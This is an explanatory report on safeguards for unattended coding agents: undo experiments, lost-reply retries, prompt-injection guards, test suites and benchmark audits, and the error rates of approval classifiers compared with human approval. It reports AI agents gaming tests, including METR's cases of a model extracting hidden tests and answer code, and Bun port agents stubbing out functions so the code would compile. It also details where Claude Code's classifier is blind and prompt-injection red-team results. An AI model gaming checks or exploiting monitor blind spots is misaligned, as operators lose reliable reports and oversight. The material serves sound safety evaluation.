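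In one example from the paper, the severity starts at 15. The repair agent installs a faulty version of a program, the severity rises to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves the service worse than it was before the repair if undo restores the earlier state exactly and nothing else changes the service in the meantime. They concede that perfect undo is hard to achieve in real systems.

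The proof covers the service only before and after each repair. While the severity stood at 30, customers were using a service twice as bad by that measure, and the undo doesn't reverse the harm to them during that time. The score also leaves out some kinds of harm, so a repair that clears every alert but publishes a password would pass the check.

Chen and colleagues tested whether undo helped by running three versions of STRATUS on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. All three versions used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

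| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Each new repair started from the damage left by the last one, which probably explains much of the difference between retrying with and without undo. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference is large. A newer model might get more repairs right the first time, which would make undo less useful.

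STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but this result is weaker evidence. In eight ITBench problems, it restarted the failing parts one by one, and the simulated fault didn't come back after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix a real fault that persists, such as a wrong setting.

Software can also check a repair before it runs. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, a 2026 design for repairing cloud services, the agent can choose only from seven kinds of action. A small program checks each proposal's scope and looks for conflicts with other actions. If it rejects the proposal, the agent gets the reason and can try again, up to three times. This makes safety depend less on the agent's judgement. The design suits jobs with a short list of possible actions, but a coding agent with a shell can do almost anything, so its operator would have to remove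 the shell before using this approach.

### When a reply from an outside service gets lost

Retrying is more dangerous when the agent doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. Suppose the agent asks a payment company to renew a subscription. The company charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, and if it sends the request again, the customer pays twice.

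*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost replies in 12 tasks, including payments, messages and database changes. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a lost reply. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. When a reply was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. With software that simply repeated failed calls, 53% of the runs with a lost reply produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

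The problem persisted with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer commercial model from 2026. It completed 81% of the normal runs, but with simple retries it produced duplicates in 66% of the runs where a reply was lost. The software repeated a failed call up to three times under a fixed rule, so these figures partly reflect that rule.

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. Sah and colleagues added keys to the agents' requests, but only three of the 12 simulated services could use them, and the overall improvement could have been due to chance. When they changed all 12 services to recognise keys, duplicates disappeared and recovery rose to 97% with the commercial models. An operator can therefore make a run much safer by checking beforehand whether the payment company supports these keys and blocking automatic retries if it doesn't.

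Keys helped less when a task with several parts failed halfway through. Sah and colleagues tested four such tasks, and neither simple retries nor keys on individual requests produced any recoveries. Software that checked what had already happened before retrying recovered in 26% of cases, all on one task where it could detect the unfinished work and had a way to complete it.

### Undoing a change after someone else has edited the same thing

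The next experiments, by Waghmare and Sufi, tested whether undoing an agent's edit preserves other people's work. In each test, an agent edited a text file, and in some tests another writer then changed a different paragraph or the same line. They compared restoring the whole file from a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and using a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version and tries to remove only the agent's changes. They tested each method in each situation on four versions of the file, which differed in characters and line endings.

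| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| Edit to another paragraph | Later edit erased, 4 of 4 | Undo postponed, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later edit kept, 4 of 4 |
| Edit to the same line | Later edit erased, 4 of 4 | Undo postponed, 4 of 4 | Undo postponed, 4 of 4 |

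Whenever there was a later edit, restoring the whole file erased it. OpenDev's shadow repository also restores whole files, so its undo could erase edits made by a colleague who shares the folder. Postponing the undo protects the colleague's work, but it leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person deals with it, which in an unattended run may be the next morning.

Waghmare and Sufi tested Git's soft reset, which moves a branch back one commit and keeps the files. It undid an ordinary commit correctly, but during a merge it lost the markers Git uses to recognize a merge in progress. If the programmer then commits again, Git records the new commit without a link to the merged branch.

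When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit is still the latest one before resetting prevents this mistake.

The database tests used SQLite, a small database that stores its data in a single file. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table, deleting the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an automatic test comparing the two would have reported a perfect recovery.

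Changes to existing rows were easier to undo safely. The tool committed each update before it returned, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old values and restored them only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked even when someone had since changed another row, and it did not overwrite later changes to the same row.

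An agent that works through a web browser can also lose a draft by closing a tab. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that Waghmare and Sufi tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor. Text came back in all three if the page had saved each change to the browser's local storage. The three setups differed in other ways, so the choice of browser may not explain Safari's different result.

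These cases show that a tool with an undo command can still destroy work. They don't measure how often undo fails in ordinary use, because Waghmare and Sufi chose them to test particular claims about recovery.

### Would a guard have stopped recorded attacks?

Some actions can't be undone, so the software has to stop them beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have required approval. The runs came from two benchmarks, one on prompt injection and one on customer service, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. 1,209 runs were harmless and 949 contained an injected attack. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible.

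A simple read/write rule requires approval for any call that would change something. The session guard instead applies the R0 to R4 classes, including the stricter rule for sending data out after the agent has read something.

| Rule | Attack actions held for approval | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Same approach, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

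The guard's whole advantage over the read/write rule comes from how it treats web visits. A request to open a web page can carry data out. For example, an agent might put a customer's details in the web address it requests, and the attacker could read them in the website's logs. The read/write rule lets this through because the request changes nothing on the operator's side. All 11 extra attack actions that the guard held came from simulated Slack tasks, where the read/write rule held only 3 of 14.

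The guard had no approved destinations in this test, so any web visit after the agent had read something needed approval. This added only nine requests overall, with 13 more in the Slack tasks and four fewer in the office tasks. A coding agent looks up documentation far more often than these agents visited websites, so the same setting could interrupt it constantly. The operator could approve common documentation sites in advance, but the guard would then add no protection against the agent sending data to those sites.

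Both rules would also stop most useful work in an unattended run. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without needing a person under the session guard, and 118 under the read/write rule. A replay can't show whether an agent would give up after a refusal or find another route to the same result.

### Simultaneous changes, live systems and people outside

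In all of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, one writer finished before the next began, though real writers can overlap. Suppose the software checks at 3:00:00 that nobody has changed a file, a colleague saves an edit one second later, and the software restores the old copy one second after that. The edit is lost even though the check passed. A database can avoid this by checking and changing a row in a single step, but with ordinary files the software needs a lock that every other program also uses. STRATUS has such a lock for its own agents, but it doesn't stop an engineer who logs in during a repair from making changes.

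The experiments also took place on test systems, usually with one deliberate fault at a time. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review of research on reliability, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test setups. It found only one study of agent applications in production. This evidence gives little basis for estimating how often rollback would succeed in a running business with many users and old software.

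None of the experiments measured effects on outsiders. UndoBench counted duplicate charges, but the payments were simulated. Waghmare and Sufi designed their file and database tests so that no outsider could see the changes. In a live shop, someone would also have to record how many customers used a bad version before the software removed it, and what it cost them.

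## Experiments on testing: what a passing test suite establishes

Rollback helps only if a person or system notices the mistake. STRATUS relied on alerts to detect mistakes, and Yan's prototype relied on exit codes. Neither would catch a payment page that runs without errors but charges the wrong amount. The usual check for code changes is a test suite.

A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether a program's behaviour is correct. A test suite is one kind, and an older version of the program or a person looking at the result can also serve as one. A programmer who reads a change has to work out what the code will do. A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, and it can do this thousands of times without anyone present. But a test checks only what its author wrote down, so it can miss an unanticipated problem that a reader might notice.

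Tests can therefore fail as a substitute for reading the code in two ways. They can check too little and let wrong code through, or the agent can find a way to pass them without doing what the user wanted.

### A wrong patch that passes

Suppose the agent fixes the shop's double charge like this:

```python
def pay(customer, order, amount):
    if (customer, amount) in already_paid:
        return "already paid"
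    charge(customer, amount)
    already_paid.add((customer, amount))
    return "paid"
```

The test places one £40 order, presses the button twice and checks that the shop charged the customer once. On the first press, the code charges the customer and records the amount. On the second, it finds that record and stops, so the test passes. But if a customer places two separate £40 orders, the shop charges for only the first. The agent should have recorded the order number instead of the amount.

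Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. Here it is 100%, because the two presses together run every line. Programmers can use coverage to find code that has no tests, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests check for the right results.

| Kind of test | How it works | Result for this patch |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | It checks that something that worked before the change still works | A test with one press and one charge passes |
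| Property-based test | A programmer states a rule, and software generates many inputs to try to break it | The rule "one charge per order" fails when the software tries two orders with the same customer and price |
| Mutation testing | Software makes small deliberate errors in the code and counts how many of them cause a test to fail | If the software removes the amount from the record, the double-press test still passes, so no test can have included a second order |
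| Held-out test | Someone keeps the test where the agent can't see it while it works | A hidden test with two £40 orders fails |

The bugs a property-based test finds depend on the inputs it generates. If a bug appears only when two orders have the same price, and the test picks prices at random from 100,000 possibilities, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the bug, and 1,000 attempts would find it only about 1% of the time. If the test picked from five typical prices instead, it would find the bug almost at once.

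It also matters who writes the tests. If an agent writes code on the assumption that the amount identifies an order, it will probably write tests on the same assumption. A test that someone else wrote from the original request is better evidence, especially if the agent can't edit it.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

Researchers also score coding agents with benchmark tests, many of which come from real projects. Audits of these benchmarks therefore give some idea of how often such tests are wrong.

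OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark built from bug reports and their fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the old code, and must fix the bug without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the others are regression tests. In 2024, OpenAI worked with engineers to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

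The 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed.
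- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These flaws mostly cause tests to reject correct code. In an unattended run, that wastes time but doesn't put bad code into the live shop. The audit gives little evidence about tests that accept wrong code. Such tests make a problem easier to pass, so the affected problems would mostly be among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

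OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, also reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

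This audit counted tests that check too little and can pass an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, while the agent review found it in 4.1%, or about 30. The true share may be higher than either figure, because the engineers and the agents reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged. The agents missed more of these weak tests than the engineers did, which is a reason not to let an agent alone decide whether a test suite is good enough for an unattended run.

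An operator cannot infer from either percentage how often a passing patch is wrong, because the agent's fix may be complete even when a test is weak, and a test suite that looks thorough can still miss a bad patch.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

To compare tests directly with human judgement, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches that AI models had written to solve problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

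The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

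The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Badly written code makes later work harder, but it may never harm a customer. An operator deciding whether to run an agent unsupervised needs to know the share of passing patches that behave wrongly, which is smaller than half.

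The agents had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, which put them at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, which made the comparison easier on the agents. The fixes were also small, with the human-written ones changing about 17 lines on average. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and models released since then may do better.

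The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports. They found only one report for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found far more tests that rejected valid solutions, but it had chosen problems that a model kept failing.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it. For example, it might write payment code that ignores a second press of the pay button only when the customer's name is "Test Customer", so the test passes but real customers still pay twice.

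ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, looked for this behaviour by changing tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the shop's case, the request would ask for a single charge while the test expected two. An agent that followed the request would fail, so every pass indicated a shortcut. An agent that finds such a conflict should report it and leave the task unfinished, which it can do even when nobody is there to answer.

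The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones also take shortcuts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Using its ReAct agent software, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

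The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. It could also be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

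An operator who relied only on the tests would count every pass, as in the last row. METR could check the runs for cheating and correct the score, but a deployment that starts automatically when the tests pass includes no such check.

METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so GPT-5.6 Sol might cheat less often on ordinary work. But the cases show that hiding tests isn't enough if the agent can reach the machine that runs them. The tests have to run the agent's code, which may be able to read the test files and send back their contents. Running the held-out tests once, after the agent has finished, on a machine with no connection back to the agent, would block the first of the two methods METR described.

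A model can also find the answer in a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commits. Copying an existing fix is sensible in ordinary work, but in a benchmark it raises the score without showing that the model could have written the fix itself.

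### The Bun port: half a million lines and a strong oracle

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. His account is detailed, but he has an interest in the translation's success.

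About 64 agents worked at once and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, so nobody could have approved each action. But Sumner watched the runs for most of the 11 days, read their output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. That is much closer supervision than an agent gets when its operator goes home for the night.

This task had an unusually good test oracle because the old program already defined the correct behaviour, so the agents didn't need to guess what users wanted. The tests existed before the port began and were written in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Few projects have this many tests, and a new feature usually has none until someone writes them.

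The tests were also only one of several checks.

| Check | What it did or found |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Reported about 16,000 errors after the first draft |
| Two AI reviewers for each change | Caught memory errors in code that compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice |
| Test suite | Failures fell from 972 test files to 23 within two days of the first CI run, and to none before the merge |
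| Sumner himself | Confirmed that the tests had really run, tried commands on his own machine and read much of the code next to the original |
| AI security reviews after the merge | Produced findings in 11 rounds, which the team addressed |
| Fuzzing after the merge, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs | Led to about 15 pull requests after 100 billion runs |

Each reviewer saw only the proposed change and was told to assume it was wrong. This kept the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewer. But the writer and the reviewers were all Claude, so they may have had some of the same blind spots.

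The agents also satisfied one instruction without doing what Sumner meant. He asked them to get every part of the program to compile, and some did so by replacing the functions that had errors with stand-ins that did nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions, and the behaviour stopped a few hours later.

Running the tests was itself risky. Some used up all of the machine's network connections, wrote gigabytes to disk or started about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited their memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. An agent that runs such a suite on a shared server could disrupt other people's work even if it changes no code.

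#### Defects the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. He reports that the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- One line of Zig both checked a result and added a file to a list. Rust removes checks of this kind from the released version of a program, so it no longer added the file, and live reloading failed in some projects. The debug version, which programmers use during development, worked correctly.
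- Bun crashed when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.
- The port contained a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

A property-based test that tried texts of many lengths would probably have found the odd-byte crash. The filename limit was harder to find, because a test would have needed hundreds of thousands of filenames. The port also copied at least one mistake from the Zig code. A test that treats the old program's output as correct can't detect such a mistake, because both versions give the same wrong answer.

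Nineteen regressions is a small number for more than half a million lines, but it includes only those found by July, before the first stable release. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 issues, but that total covers the whole program and doesn't show how many were porting mistakes. The port also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release, according to Sumner's July account.

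#### Did anyone change the tests?

Sumner writes that no tests were skipped or deleted during the port. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report on the port, cites critics who say some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, because a test can be edited without being skipped or deleted.

Some edits may have been legitimate. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test even though it had improved on the old version. Either the test or the program had to change. An operator who only counts passing tests can't tell an edit like this from cheating, so someone has to read every test the agent altered. Blocking the agent from editing tests is safer for an unattended run, but then the agent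 has to leave cases like this for a person.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

A staged release gives a new version to a few users first, and to more only if it works. It tests the version in production, with real customers and data.

Sumner merged Bun's Rust port on 14 May, and people who wanted to try it could install a trial version, known as a canary. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in a release of 17 June. The first stable Bun release written in Rust came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), 14 weeks after every test had passed. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, criticises the team for repeatedly announcing release dates and missing them. The release also contained many new features, so the port may not account for the whole delay, but passing the tests clearly didn't make the program ready to release.

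The software company Prisma tested the Rust canary on failures it had already seen. To look for a memory leak, it ran the same script on the old version and the Rust version. The old version was using more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed at or below about 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds. Prisma then launched a public trial of its hosting service on the Rust version. The test was good evidence that this leak was gone, but couldn't show whether the port had introduced other faults.

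People can become part of a staged release without choosing to. In July, the programmer Simon Willison inspected his copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0, which had no stable release at the time. Willison (2026) concluded that the Rust version of Bun was already running on millions of devices. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise.

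A staged release would limit how many of the shop's customers a bad fix could reach. If the first stage includes 1% of 5,000 customers, a fix that overcharges people affects at most 50 of them before the next stage. With automatic rollback, software compares the error rates of the new and old versions and moves everyone back to the old one if the new one's is higher. This needs no human action, but the shop must still refund anyone it overcharged.

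The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share p of payments and the first stage handles n independent payments, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one payment in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 payments has about a 10% chance of showing it. The shop would need about 30,000 payments to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, one failure may not trigger a rollback, because some payments fail for ordinary reasons such as an expired card.

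The rollback software must also measure the right thing. With the wrong patch described earlier, the shop reports "already paid" when a customer places a second £40 order, and the error rate stays at zero. To catch this, someone has to think of comparing the number of orders with the number of charges, which requires much the same insight as writing the missing test.

### What tests rarely cover

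Most tests check that a program works when people use it as intended, but attackers look for unintended uses. Suppose the agent's new payment page shows the details of any order whose number appears in the web address. Every test that opens a customer's own order passes, but an attacker can read other customers' orders by changing the number. A staged release may not reveal the problem either, because the attacker's requests succeed and don't count as errors. Bun's team also used separate security reviews, which produced findings even though every test had passed.

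Some faults appear only when a system is busy or has run for a long time. In the payment patch, the shop charges the customer first and records the payment afterwards. If two presses arrive at almost the same moment, the second can look for the record before the first has saved it, and the customer pays twice. A test that presses the button, waits for the answer and presses again will never trigger this fault. A short test can also miss a fault that builds up over time. Sumner found that the last Zig version of Bun failed to release about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to combine a set of files. A single run looked normal, but after 2,000 runs Bun was using 6.7 GB, compared with 0.6 GB for the Rust version. The small first stage of a gradual release doesn't test a system under full load, so a fault that depends on load may not appear until the new version has reached everyone.

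Data migrations, which convert stored data to a new format, are also hard to test, because a test database usually holds a few tidy records, while the shop's real one may contain ten years of orders, including some in formats that current staff have never seen. A migration also makes automatic rollback unreliable, because the old version of the program may not be able to read the new format. Programmers often deal with this by adding the new column next to the old one, filling in both for a while, and deleting the old column only after the new version has worked reliably. An agent could add the new column and start filling in both overnight, and leave the deletion for a person.

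Tests usually replace outside services with stand-ins. A simulated payment company answers every request instantly and has no other customers. Suppose the agent makes the shop retry failed payments immediately until they succeed. This change passes every test, but if the real company has an outage, the shop will send it thousands of extra requests while the company is trying to recover. The shop's error rate would rise during the outage with either version, so a comparison between versions might not trigger a rollback. A limit on outgoing requests, set where the agent can't change it, would protect the payment company even if nobody had written a test for retries during an outage.

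## Experiments comparing human approval with automated checks

A test suite checks the code an agent produces, so it can't stop the agent from deleting a database while it works. Stopping a dangerous command requires a check before it runs, either by an approval classifier or by a person answering permission prompts. Both kinds of check have a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions they let through, and a false-block rate, which is the share of harmless actions they stop.

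### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't send every tool call to its classifier. Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order:

1. If the user has written a rule that covers the call, the rule normally decides.
2. Reads run at once, and so do edits to files in the working folder, except for protected files such as Git's own records and Claude Code's settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and calls to outside services.

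Edits in the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later with version control, and checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. This means that nothing checks a bad edit to the shop's payment code when the agent makes it. A user's own rule that allows a test command may also allow it with a harmful option that the user didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends such rules and sends almost every shell command to the classifier.

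In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier had two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gave a one-word answer. If it allowed the call, the call ran. Otherwise the same model reasoned through the same material step by step and gave the final answer. Most calls are harmless, so the software seldom had to wait for the slower stage.

The classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It removed the results of tool calls because an attacker's hidden instructions would arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send the shop's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the agent's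 attempt to send the passwords, which the user never asked for.

This design can leave the classifier without information it needs. In the "cancel my job" case, for instance, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. But when Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The current version also receives the project's written instructions for the agent and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, a report on whether there is any.

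Before the agent receives the results of a tool call, a separate program scans them for hidden instructions. If the program finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still delivers the results.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, while a run with no user present now continues. This avoids losing a night's work if the blocks were mistakes, but the older rule of ending the run was safer when they were correct. An agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions may be confused or under an attacker's influence. If the checking service returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

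### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the figures measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

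The second stage reduces interruptions but increases misses. At these rates, if an agent made 400 harmless calls overnight, the fast filter alone would block about 34 of them, and both stages together would block one or two.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an unattended run, but it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic has since moved the default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 and changed its rules, so the current miss rate may differ.

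In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the shared host. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

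The same problem could arise in the shop if the programmer asks the agent to "sort out the duplicate orders". She may want it to mark them, but deleting them would also fit the request.

Anthropic's documentation now states how specific a user's consent must be. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. While auto mode is on, user consent cannot lift the built-in block on sending private data to untrusted places. These rules are still instructions to a model, which may misapply them, and the March classifier already had instructions against treating vague requests as consent. An operator who needs a firm limit can write a deny rule, which the software applies before the classifier runs.

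### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether 17% is a bad miss rate depends partly on how many dangerous actions people would miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

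The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The other figures in this table follow from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

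Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

The study has other limits. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, and someone who approves a dangerous command in a test environment might refuse it on their employer's server. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The company reported no false-block rates for this experiment, so the results don't show how often people or the classifier would have stopped a harmless command.

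The choice of commands may also have helped the classifier. Each command replaced an unrelated prompt, so the tester's instructions were unlikely to contain anything the classifier could mistake for consent to the command. That mistake was the usual cause of the misses in March.

These limits probably don't account for the whole gap. If people working on their own code were three times as alert, they would stop about 41% of the commands, less than half the share the classifier stopped. The high approval rates in everyday use also suggest that the limits don't fully explain the gap. But the experiment tested people answering a stream of prompts, and an engineer reading one database migration before running it might do much better.

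The experiment suggests that the shop's programmer would add little protection by staying up all night to approve commands, but it doesn't show that missing 11% of dangerous commands is safe enough for her to leave the agent unsupervised.

### Deliberate attacks

Attackers try to make dangerous actions look ordinary, so the results for clearly dangerous commands may not apply to attacks. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against one set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on another set that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is better evidence than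 the overall figure, which includes attacks that Anthropic had prepared for.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times. In each scenario, a successful attack could have led to harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | None of the 720 attempts |
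| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, OpenAI's automated approval | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The companies' results differ mostly because some models resisted attacks better than others. Attacks on the Claude models almost never worked even without checks, so auto mode had very little to stop, and the test is weak evidence about its classifier. The test is better evidence about Auto-review, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 69% less often with it than with full access.

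If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But each scenario was repeated ten times, and repeats give less information than new scenarios. Counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against a current model might succeed more often. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which could change the Codex results.

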